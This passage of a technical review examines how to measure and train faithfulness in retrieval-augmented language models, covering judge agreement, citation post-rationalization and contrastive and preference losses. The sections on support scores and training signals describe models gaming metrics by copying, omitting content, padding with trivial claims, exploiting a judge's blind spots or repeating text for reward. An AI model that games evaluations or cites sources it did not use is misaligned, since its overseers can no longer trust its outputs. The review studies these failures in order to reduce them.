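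Other comparisons show a larger gap between human and model judges. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96. Each expert's scores had a correlation above 0.77 with those of a GPT-5.1 judge, which is fairly strong but well below the correlation between the two experts.

Judges differ considerably in how often they agree with a human annotator. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had an annotator check 492 sentences from 100 summaries against their sources. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, disagreed on up to 29%. Because only one person annotated the sentences, some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

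Overall agreement can also hide a judge's weakness at finding unsupported text, especially when most of the text is supported. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), people and a judge assessed whether the evidence supported 500 reasoning traces, the steps that a model writes before its final answer. The judge agreed with the people on 91.6% of traces. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75. But the people failed only 108 traces, so a judge that passed every trace would have agreed with them 78.4% of the time. The actual judge passed 25 of those 108 traces, or 23%.

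Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, shows how misleading the overall figure can be. The study compared judges with physicians on whether medical answers met a set of written criteria. The criteria covered general quality, so this wasn't a test of faithfulness, but the same problem arises:

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement on criteria met | Agreement on criteria not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
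| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but missed more than half the failures. GPT-5 found most of the failures but rejected many answers the physicians accepted. A developer choosing a judge therefore needs separate error rates for supported and unsupported answers.

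Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, because judges can share the same mistakes. *RECOM* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.853 among three judges of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. That calculation combined real answers to Reddit questions with randomly mismatched ones, which are easy to reject. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), three judges labeled more than 640,000 reasoning steps as supported or unsupported by the supplied text, and all three agreed on 79.2% of them.

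Pham and colleagues then had people label 437 traces on which the judges had disagreed. The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.82), though these traces also contained some easy steps. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Because the sample was chosen to be difficult, this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but it shows that checking only the final answer can miss many traces with unsupported steps.

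### Citations attached after the answer

All the metrics above compare a finished answer with a passage, so they measure support. Testing evidence dependence requires changing or removing the passage, for example by substituting a random or counterfactual one, or by comparing the answer's probability with and without it. In Abbas and colleagues' study, an automatic support checker could not replace such a test.

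A model can also settle on an answer and then cite any passage that seems to match it, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the documents shouldn't change a citation if the citation shows where the answer came from. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with citations, added those phrases to other documents and asked the questions again.

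The model's new answer contained the same phrase in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added phrase.

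Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, giving it five passages per question and requiring one citation per sentence. Their measure is

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | phrase added) − P(cites the passage | no phrase added)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still among its passages.

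Adding a phrase to an uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web text. For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the rate attributable to the phrase was 11–20% when Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the relevant claim. The control without the phrase is especially important for these passages. After the phrase was added, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization, but it cited them 100% of the time without the phrase because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages it already cited.

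These rates are much lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan included cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. The phrase reappeared in 60–74% of answers in their control runs, so excluding the other cases would probably raise the 14% rate to no more than about 25%. The two studies also used different models and chose their phrases differently.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words really are there. They didn't check by hand how often this interpretation was reasonable. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have read about Heath Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. The test does show that a few words can redirect a citation, so a citation is unreliable evidence of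 where an answer came from.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to change this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None showed a detectable improvement, and one was three percentage points worse on the web dataset. The study could reliably detect a change of about seven points. Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, so the agents may behave differently when they search for their own.

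### What support scores reward

Copying is the safest way to score well on most of these metrics. A sentence copied verbatim from the passage has perfect word overlap and passes any sound test of support, even if it doesn't answer the question. The checker is more likely to misjudge a paraphrase or a conclusion that combines two facts. An answer that quotes the passage can therefore score higher than an equally faithful one that explains it.

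Short answers have an advantage when the metric requires every claim to be supported. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported. An answer with three claims then passes 86% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. Claim precision does not favor the shorter answer in this way, because its expected value is 95% for both. But a model can still raise its precision by leaving out the least certain claims, which may be the ones the user needs.

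A model can also raise claim precision by adding obvious claims that are sure to be supported. If the museum answer included six more supported facts about the museum's opening year and opening days, its precision would rise from 75% to 90%, even though the answer would be longer and less useful and would still contain the false statement about adults.

Most support metrics also ignore omissions. If the model deletes everything after "The museum is open every day except Monday", its score rises to 100% on word overlap, entailment and claim precision, but the answer no longer mentions the cost. A model that abstains omits everything and leaves no claims to check, so claim precision is 0/0 and the developer has to decide what score to give it.

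Measuring omissions requires a record of what a good answer should contain. Ren uses *key-fact recall*, the share of an expert's list of key facts that appear in the answer, with half credit for partial mentions. For the museum question, the list might be the opening days, the adult price and free entry for young children. The full museum answer includes the opening days and part of the rule about children, so it scores 1.5 out of 3. Cutting the answer to its first sentence lowers its recall to 1 out of 3 but raises its claim precision to 100%. FACTS Grounding covers omissions less precisely, by first checking that a response addresses the request.

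### From a measurement to a training signal

A metric that is accurate enough to compare models can be too inaccurate to train one. The judge that assessed 500 reasoning traces passed 23% of those that people considered unsupported and failed about 4% of the rest. Suppose it has the same error rates on 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsupported. It would flag 77 of the unsupported answers and 39 supported ones, so it would estimate the unsupported share at 11.6%. That is close to the true 10% because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. In training, they don't cancel out because each verdict affects the model separately. The 23 unsupported answers that pass would receive full credit, and the model could learn to produce more like them.

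For training, the most important figure is how often a metric accepts an unsupported answer. Developers need to measure this rate on text from the model they are training, because that model's errors may be subtler than those in a benchmark. The metric also has to distinguish between similar answers to the same question, such as two that differ only in a date. The judges in *RECOM* gave real answers average faithfulness scores of about 3 out of 5 and mismatched ones just over 1, but a metric that can tell those apart could still miss a wrong date.

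Scoring individual claims is more useful than giving a single verdict on the whole answer, because training can then discourage unsupported claims without discouraging the supported ones around them. The score also has to account for completeness and give abstention a deliberately chosen value, because otherwise the model can score well by saying very little.

A developer should evaluate the trained model with people or with a judge that was not used in training. If a judge consistently misses some kind of error, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to exploit this, and evaluation with the same judge would show an improvement. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* used the same Qwen model as a judge in training and in its main evaluation, and acknowledges that its human check reduces the resulting circularity but does not eliminate it.

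Compute also limits the choice of measure, since reinforcement learning may require scores for many answers to every question. Word overlap takes almost no compute, a small checker takes fairly little, and a large judge that examines every claim takes a lot. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test as a penalty during training, which would need no judge but would require running the model again with an altered passage. That extra run is hard to avoid if the aim is to check whether an answer depends on the evidence, which a support score can't detect.

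## Putting the evidence into supervised training

As shown earlier, the likelihood objective rewards faithful answers if the evidence supports every reference answer and the model can't guess the reference answer without reading the evidence. Developers can therefore keep the loss and change the training data to meet these conditions. They can also add the supporting sentences to the text the model must predict.

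### Keeping only supported references

The simplest change is to drop the examples that fail a support check:

L = −Σ log p(y | q, e), summed over examples whose reference y a checker accepts given e

If the checker is perfect, no reference answer contains an unsupported detail, so training doesn't reward the model for producing one. Yehudai and colleagues also trained models on the data that passed their entailment filter, described in the previous section. A language model had written these questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, at a few cents each. They fine-tuned Flan-xl, which Google had already trained on many tasks, on 10,000 examples from each dataset. The human-written datasets included ASQA, a set of long answers to ambiguous questions. They then scored the fine-tuned models' answers with an entailment model.

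| Source of the answers | Entailment score on ASQA | Entailment score on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 25.3 | 2.7 |
| Flan-xl trained on ELI5 | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| Flan-xl trained on ASQA | 55.7 | 34.3 |
| Flan-xl trained on filtered synthetic data | 75.5 | 43.3 |
| Flan-xl without further training | 88.7 | 84.9 |

The passages hardly ever supported the human answers in ELI5, so a model that imitated those answers well would seldom be faithful. Training on the synthetic data raised the entailment score from 5.6 to 43.3, while word overlap with the references was almost the same (a ROUGE-L of 13.2 against 13.1). However, the entailment model that produced this score had also filtered the training data, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that pass its filter. K-Precision, which was not used in the filtering, also rose, from 29.0 to 60.4. The untrained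 Flan-xl scored highest because it gave short answers, mostly copied from the passage.

Filtering meets only the first condition, because the model can still answer from memory.

### Passages that contradict memory

Counterfactual passages address the second condition because they make the answer to a question vary with the passage, as it did with the contracts. If a training set pairs the question about 1917 once with the original passage and the answer "Germany", and once with an edited passage and the answer "Taiwan", a model that ignores the passage can't get its average loss on those two examples below 0.69 nats. With the original and ten different substitutes, the minimum is 2.40 nats.

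Longpre and colleagues added an edited copy of each training example whose retrieved passage contained the answer, which made the training set a quarter larger. They then measured the memorization ratio on edited passages and accuracy on the original ones:

| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
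| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New questions, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| Questions about news articles | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model got worse at repeating answers from its training set but gained 4 to 7 percentage points on unfamiliar material. The largest gain came on questions where it had rarely repeated a memorized answer before, so the training seems to have improved its reading more generally. The edits may not be the only cause, because every edited passage contained its answer. Adding them therefore also raised the share of training passages that contained an answer, which reduces memorization by itself.

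An edited passage is useful only if the new answer depends on it. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) check this in *COFFEQA* before training a small model to imitate a larger one. They keep an edited passage if the larger model gives the intended new answer and if the passage makes that answer easier to predict. With 32 pairs of original and edited passages, T5 models scored 8.77 points higher on TriviaQA than with original passages alone. The scores measure agreement with the reference answers, so they don't directly measure faithfulness.

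Automatic editing works mainly for names, dates and numbers. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 counterfactual examples but had to discard 43% of their source questions, mostly because the answer wasn't a named entity. Explanations and yes-or-no answers need another method. Swapping names also wouldn't teach a model to notice a negation, such as the "did not win" that an earlier reader overlooked.

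Some edits produce poor training data. One passage says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". Another example printed in the paper gives Sri Lanka as the new answer, but its passage still says the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. If the dataset also contains this mismatch, it trains the model to give an unsupported answer. The automatic audit, which found no errors in 200 examples, covered only the half of the data that came from SQuAD.

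### One answer from the passage and one from memory

Training on false passages can make a model too likely to repeat false claims from the passages it is given. Once its memorization ratio is near zero, it has probably lost most of the protection that memorized answers gave against planted misinformation.

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and an edited passage says Brazil, the target is "Brazil" followed by "Ukraine". The loss is

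L = −log p(c | q, e) − log p(m | q, e, c)

where c is the passage's answer and m is the original reference. For some training examples they removed the passage or replaced it with a random one, and the first answer became "unanswerable".

They also trained versions that gave only the passage's answer, which show the effect of each kind of example. All used a T5 with 11 billion parameters:

| Training passages | Accuracy, original passages | Accuracy, edited passages | Abstains on random passages |
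|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 66.8% | Not trained to abstain |
| Original and edited | 80.7% | 79.6% | Not trained to abstain |
| Original, empty and random | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All four kinds | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |

Edited passages made the training on abstention far more effective. Without them, the two-answer model often gave its remembered answer where it should have given the passage's answer. The random passages were easy to reject, though, because they had nothing to do with the question. A retrieved passage that is on topic but lacks the answer would be a harder test.

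The second answer, which was supposed to come from memory, did not make the model follow edited passages any better (84.9% with it, 85.0% without), but it lets a user see when the passage and the model's memory disagree. However, only 44.7% of the remembered answers matched the original reference when the passage was false. With no passage, 31.1% matched overall, and 7.4% matched on questions whose answers had not appeared in fine-tuning. The passage could also influence the remembered answer. When an edited passage replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak for both answers.

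### Writing the supporting sentences first

Another approach is to make the model identify its evidence before it answers. Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, did this with PathFid, a version of the Fusion-in-Decoder reader. It numbers the sentences in each passage and learns to write the titles of the relevant passages, the numbers of the supporting sentences, and then the answer. If s stands for the titles and sentence numbers, the loss is

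L = −log p(s | q, e) − log p(y | q, e, s)

For the adult ticket price in the museum example, the target would be the passage's title, "sentence 3" and "8 euros". A model that gives sentence 3 a probability of 0.5 now has a loss of 0.69 nats, even if it is certain of the price. The objective therefore rewards finding the evidence. But the evidence and answer terms are separate, so a model that finds the right sentence and then recalls the price from memory can reach the same minimum loss.

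Yavuz and colleagues tested PathFid on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.8%, and the share of answers that appeared in the annotated supporting sentences rose from 90.8% to 92.1%. A second version, PathFid+, reached 72.7% and 95.6%. It also encoded passages in pairs so that the model could relate them to each other, which probably accounts for much of the extra gain.

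PathFid often answered correctly without listing exactly the right evidence. On comparison questions with four supporting sentences, it listed exactly the right set 5.4% of the time but answered 63.8% correctly. Incomplete lists counted as failures, so some of them may have been good enough. Yavuz and colleagues accept that the listed evidence is only an implicit indication of how the model reached its answer.

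A model can also learn to write plausible reasoning that has little effect on its output. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, addressed this by rewarding reasoning that let another model predict how the first would respond to altered inputs. Training a model to imitate good explanations does not test whether its reasoning supports such predictions. With their method, prediction improved by 35 percentage points for planted cues but only 2 points for more general alterations.

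### Predicting each part from the others

Du and Zhao (2025), in *Evidence-Enhanced Triplet Generation Framework for Hallucination Alleviation in Generative Question Answering*, add two tasks to ordinary question answering. In their method, EATQA, the model also learns to find the supporting sentences given the question and answer, and to reconstruct the question given the supporting sentences and answer. The total loss is

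L = 0.3 L(sentences) + L(answer) + 0.3 L(question)

The middle term includes a KL divergence:

L(answer) = −log p(y | q, e, s) + 0.5 KL(p(y | q, e) ‖ p(y | q, s))

Here e is the whole document and s is the supporting sentences. Minimizing the divergence trains the model to give the same answer from the document as from those sentences alone. After training, it can answer from the document without writing out the sentences first. A model that ignored both texts would also have a divergence of zero, so this term does not guarantee that the model uses either one.

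EATQA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters from 57.2% to 61.8% on MultiRC, whose questions require several sentences from a document. Removing the question task lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and removing the task of finding sentences lowered it by 1.0. With the document, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.2% on questions the model got wrong without it, but fell from 88.8% to 85.8% on questions the model could already answer. We would expect this if the model relied more on the document, but each model's closed-book answers determined its two groups, so the groups didn't contain exactly the same questions for both models.

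The training data had no annotated supporting sentences, so the model selected its own. Du and Zhao kept a selection if the model could produce the reference answer from it, but a model might also produce that answer from memory. The check also assumes that the reference answer is correct. In their main example, the question is how long after the Osprey aircraft resumed flights the Air Force began using it. The document says that flights resumed in 2002 and that the Air Force began using the aircraft in 2008, after testing it in 2006. The paper's answer is four years, but the document seems to support six. Selecting sentences that lead to "four years" would reinforce the mistake.

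### Mixing in a reader's scores

Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, change how the model computes each word's probability. Their system, RBG, has a reader that scores every sentence in the retrieved documents as possible evidence. The probability of writing the word w is

P(w) = g × P_gen(w) + (1 − g) × P_read(w)

P_gen comes from an ordinary generator, and P_read gives higher probability to words in the sentences that the reader scored highly. The model computes a new weight g for each word. If the generator gives a word a probability of 0.10, the reader gives it 0.40 and g is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.25, and the loss on that word falls from 2.30 to 1.39 nats. Training therefore rewards the reader for scoring sentences highly when they contain the reference's words, even if those sentences don't support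 what the reference states.

RBG also had an extra pretraining task, restoring missing words in a sentence with the help of related documents. On MS MARCO, its ROUGE-L was 24.72, against 24.64 for a Fusion-in-Decoder baseline. Human judges saw a much larger difference, preferring RBG for factual correctness 62% of the time and the baseline 4%, with ties in the remaining cases. On Natural Questions, however, both systems' long answers contained the expected short answer 43.93% of the time.

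When the researchers substituted random passages, RBG's ROUGE-L fell to 22.84, so the system used its documents. They didn't report the same test for the baseline, so it is unclear how much of that reliance came from the new method. The scores can also lead the model to copy one sentence and neglect another. In one answer, RBG called the Dow Jones Industrial Average the oldest Dow average, although the Transportation Average was older according to a retrieved sentence.

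### Recalling a fact before answering

A closed-book model has no passage to point to, but it can write down a relevant fact first. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to do this with three terms:

L = −log p(y | q) − log p(k | q) − log p(y | q, k)

Here k is a fact from Wikipedia that supports the answer. The first term is the usual closed-book loss. The other terms reward recalling the fact and answering from it. Together they equal −log p(k, y | q), the loss for generating the fact and then the answer. The full method also includes the extra weight on names described earlier.

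The gains were small. On TruthfulQA, the share of probability on true answers rose from 37.8% to 38.6%, while the model's accuracy at choosing the best answer fell from 24.6% to 24.5%. On FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.9% for news and from 58.7% to 61.1% for Wikipedia. Neither test measures whether the answer follows from the recalled fact.

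If the model hasn't stored the fact, the second term carries the same risk as training on unknown answers. The third term then trains the model to answer from whatever it wrote, so an invented fact could lead to an answer that agrees with it perfectly.

### Learning only from good answers

All these methods still train the model to reproduce reference answers. If the reference for the museum question is "Adults pay 8 euros", the loss cannot mark the false answer "Adults enter free" as worse than the faithful "An adult ticket costs 8 euros", because neither matches the reference.

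Filtering doesn't help here because it removes unsupported answers from the training data instead of training the model to avoid them. The discarded answers could be especially informative if the model generated them, because they would show which mistakes it tends to make.

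## Training with contrasts between supported and unsupported answers

A contrastive loss trains a model on both an answer it should give and one it should avoid. For the museum question, a developer might pair the faithful "Adults pay 8 euros" with the false "Adults enter free" and train the model to prefer the faithful answer. Likelihood training cannot single out the false answer in this way.

Ishii, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Learning for Inference in Dialogue* that ordinary training never shows a model wrong answers. In a preliminary multiple-choice test on what speakers in a conversation imply, a model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 83.9 to 96.6 when training included the wrong options. Gains in generation may be smaller, because writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one.

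### Lowering a named answer

The most direct method adds an *unlikelihood* term to the loss:

L = −log p(y⁺) − λ Σₜ log(1 − p(y⁻ₜ))

Here y⁺ is the faithful answer, y⁻ₜ is the t-th token of the unfaithful one, and λ is the penalty's weight. All the probabilities depend on the question, the evidence and the preceding tokens. If the model gives an unwanted token probability p, the penalty lowers that token's score by λp. It raises the other tokens' scores by the same total, split in proportion to their probabilities.

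In the earlier example about 1917, the model gave "Germany" a probability of 0.60, "Austria-Hungary" 0.20, "The Ottoman Empire" 0.15 and "Japan" 0.05. With λ = 1, penalizing the unsupported "Austria-Hungary" lowers its score by 0.20 and raises the scores of "Germany" by 0.15 and "The Ottoman Empire" by 0.04. It also raises the score of "Japan" by 0.01, even though that answer is unsupported too.

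Penalizing every token of an unfaithful answer can do harm, because most of its words may be fine. "Adults enter free" and "Adults pay 8 euros" start with the same word, so the penalty would make that word less likely in both. A developer can instead penalize only the words that make the answer false, or compare whole sentences.

### Comparing sentences

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, compare sentences in a method called GenDiE. For a faithful sentence a and an unfaithful sentence a′ that could follow the same text, the loss is

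L = −log P(a) − λ log σ(log [odds(a) / odds(a′)])

The odds of a sentence are P/(1 − P), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P is the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities, so a sentence is not penalized for being long. Suppose P is 0.6 for the faithful sentence and 0.5 for the unfaithful one. The comparison term is then 0.51 before it is multiplied by λ, which is 0.5 in GenDiE. If P for the unfaithful sentence falls to 0.2, the comparison term drops to 0.15, while the likelihood term stays at 0.51.

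In the first round of training, the faithful sentences come from human answers in ASQA. The model writes the unfaithful ones by continuing the same answer without seeing the passages. In later rounds, it sees the passages and writes several candidates for each sentence. The method keeps the answer that best matches the reference and pairs each sentence in that answer with an alternative that the model scored lower.

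The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. An entailment model scored faithfulness. ConFiQA is a test whose passages contain altered facts, and the correct answers are the ones the passages state.

| Training | Faithfulness, ASQA | Faithfulness, ConFiQA | Correct, ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, likelihood only | 57.5 | 40.7 | 34.6 |
| Human answers, with negatives | 64.8 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
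| Model's own sentences, with negatives | 69.2 | 70.2 | 73.7 |
| Model's own whole answers, with negatives | 56.5 | 66.2 | 77.9 |

The top two rows use the same human answers, so the difference between them is good evidence that the negatives helped. Comparing whole answers worked well on ConFiQA, where answers are short, but did not improve faithfulness on ASQA. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the model trained on whole answers gave the right date but also called the phone a "game-changer", which the passages did not say. Comparing whole answers can miss such additions.

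### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of it from before this training. Its loss for a pair of answers is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p is the current model's probability, p₀ is the frozen copy's, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on how much the probability of each answer has changed relative to the other.

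Take the edited passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan. Before training, the model gives the faithful answer "Taiwan" a probability of 0.20 and the remembered "Germany" 0.60. With β = 0.1, training could lead to either of these outcomes:

| | "Taiwan" | "Germany" | Other answers | DPO loss | Likelihood loss on "Taiwan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
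| "Taiwan" rises | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 2.30 |

DPO gives the lowest loss when both answers become less probable, even though the faithful answer, "Taiwan", is then half as probable as before. This is because the probability of "Taiwan" relative to "Germany" has grown by a factor of 30, compared with 15 when "Taiwan" becomes more probable. The loss does not account for the 89% of probability that now belongs to answers outside the pair.

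A small DPO update can make the faithful answer less probable, because the same weights produce both answers and the answers often share most of their words. Suppose the faithful answer is "Adults pay 8 euros" and the unfaithful one is "Adults pay 6 euros". The probability of "Adults pay" cancels out of the loss, so it can halve without changing the loss. An update that makes "euros" less probable after "6" may also make it less probable after "8". Adding the likelihood loss on the faithful answer discourages both effects, and GenDiE's loss already includes such a term.

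In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models to follow passages that contradict their memory. They also created the ConFiQA dataset by having GPT-4 write passages about real facts and then replacing some of those facts. In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American in the passages, and Željko Komšić is the US president. When the question asks for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship, the preferred response concludes "Željko Komšić" and the rejected one concludes "Charles III".

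The table shows how often models followed the passage on questions about a single altered fact:

| Model | Before training | Likelihood on faithful answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The gains from DPO are large, but the comparison with likelihood training may exaggerate the value of negative examples. Longpre and colleagues' model learned to follow edited passages through likelihood training alone. Likelihood training barely changed the models here, so it may have been too light for a fair comparison. Rewording the prompt, without any training, raised Llama 2's result to 77.3%.

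In all these pairs, the passage is wrong and the rejected answer is true. A model can therefore lower its loss by choosing whichever answer seems less likely from memory, a rule that would fail on ordinary passages. Bi and colleagues also tested on TruthfulQA, where the models' scores changed by about two points at most. But TruthfulQA questions come without passages, so the test couldn't reveal this problem.

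### Comparing internal representations

The contrast can also apply to a model's internal representations of answers. Fu (2025), in *SI-FACT*, gives a model a passage, a question and an answer, and takes the network's final vector for the last token as a summary of all three. Training brings the vector for the reference answer, h, closer to that for a paraphrase of it, h⁺, and moves it away from those for three unfaithful answers, h⁻ᵢ. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

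L = −log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sim(h, h⁻ᵢ)/τ))]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar vectors. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to each unfaithful answer gives a loss of 0.74. If the unfaithful similarities fall to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.05. The formula contains no answer probabilities, so the loss affects what the model writes only indirectly, by changing the shared weights.

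The model writes its own negative examples. One adds outside information, one contradicts the passage, and one fails to answer the question. In one case, according to the passage, Arnold Schwarzenegger persuaded a company to make a civilian Humvee in 1992 and bought the first two. One negative example for a question about the year is that he owned two of the first civilian Hummers. The passage supports that statement, so training against it teaches relevance and could even make the model less faithful.

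On ECARE_KRE, a test with misleading passages, Llama 3 followed the passage 57.3% of the time before training and 76.0% after. But labelling the passage and question in the prompt raised the untrained model's result to 68.9%. On another test, COSE_KRE, the trained model scored 54.2% and the untrained model with the labelled prompt scored 51.7%. Fu didn't compare the method with likelihood training on the same faithful answers, so it's unclear how much the negative examples contributed.

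### Where the unfaithful answers come from

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making negative examples for its method, RHIO. Swapping names or relationships in faithful answers helped only slightly. Prompting a model to write unfaithful answers worked better. The best negative examples came from disabling 100 of the model's *retrieval heads*, the attention heads that copy information from the input. These answers contained a mix of errors similar to the model's usual ones, and a model learned more from its own errors than from another model's.

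RHIO uses these negatives without DPO. It adds one marker to the input for faithful answers and another for unfaithful ones, and trains the model to produce both kinds:

L = −log p(y⁺ | faithful marker, q, e) − log p(y⁻ | unfaithful marker, q, e)

When the model is in use, the software supplies the faithful marker. It can also run the model with the unfaithful marker and favour words that are more probable with the faithful one.

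For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average share of supported statements was 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on faithful answers, 80.0% with the markers, and 82.4% with the extra comparison during writing. People judged 87.5% of a 13-billion-parameter version's answers fully supported, up from 76.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and rated them more complete. However, on ELI5 questions, the automatically measured share of expected claims included in the answers fell from 47.7% to 42.8%.

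Each way of making negatives can leave clues that let a model tell supported answers from unsupported ones without checking the evidence. A swapped name, for example, may look implausible in its sentence. In GenDiE's first round, people wrote the faithful sentences and a model wrote the unfaithful ones, so the model could lower its loss by learning to prefer human style. Later rounds avoid this because the model writes both kinds of sentence. The version that kept using human sentences got worse on ConFiQA by some measures as training continued, which is consistent with the model learning to prefer human style but doesn't prove it.

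Even without the passage, a model that knows the subject may write an answer that the passage supports. If the developer labels that answer unfaithful, training penalizes a faithful answer. Li and colleagues filter GenDiE's first-round negatives for this reason, but the filter relies on the untrained model's own scores.

As in likelihood training on counterfactual passages, using both versions of a passage can remove such clues. The developer prefers "Taiwan" for the edited passage and "Germany" for the original. If DPO training shifts the balance between them by the same amount m for both passages, the average loss is

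½ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ log(1 + eᵐ)

This is never below log 2, the loss before training, so the model has to use the evidence to do better.

### The same answer with and without a document

A contrast can also keep the answer fixed and change the evidence. The difference log p(y | q, e) − log p(y | q), described earlier as the saving from reading, measures how much the evidence raises the answer's probability. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to reward answers that the model writes itself. It trains the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

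The training data identify which documents support the reference answer. For each sampled answer, the method computes its log-probability with all the documents, then again with each supporting document removed. The answer's *evidential contribution* is the largest drop:

C(y) = log p(y | q, D) − min over d of log p(y | q, D without d)

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −4 with all the documents, −14 without document A, and −9 without document B. Its contribution is 10, the larger of the two drops. Because the smaller drop is ignored, an answer that relies on one document can score as well as one that combines both. In practice, using the average drop gave similar results.

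Longer answers can accumulate larger contributions, so the reward divides by the square root of the number of tokens, T:

R(y) = C(y)/√T if C(y) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The example scores 10/√16 = 2.5, and a 64-token answer would need a contribution of 20 to match it. Without length correction, the model learned to repeat itself until it reached the output limit. Dividing by T stopped answers from growing but hindered learning. With √T, answer length rose at first and then levelled off. The threshold removes small contributions, which may be noise, and gives zero to answers that the documents make less probable.

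If the reward were only R, the documents' contribution to an answer, an answer that accurately repeats a mistaken document could still score highly. Tan and colleagues call such an answer "faithfully wrong". They therefore rescale R to run from 0 to 1 among the answers to each question, then multiply it by 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and by 0 if it doesn't. A correct answer with the lowest R in its group gets zero, just as a wrong answer does. The method therefore distinguishes a supported answer that depends on the documents from one that the model would have given anyway.

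They tested Qwen3 models on PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that models can't answer from memory, and on MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents. Both tests measure accuracy:

| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | Correctness reward | Contribution reward | Contribution × correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B with reasoning, PRGB | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| 8B with reasoning, MuSiQue | 66.8 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
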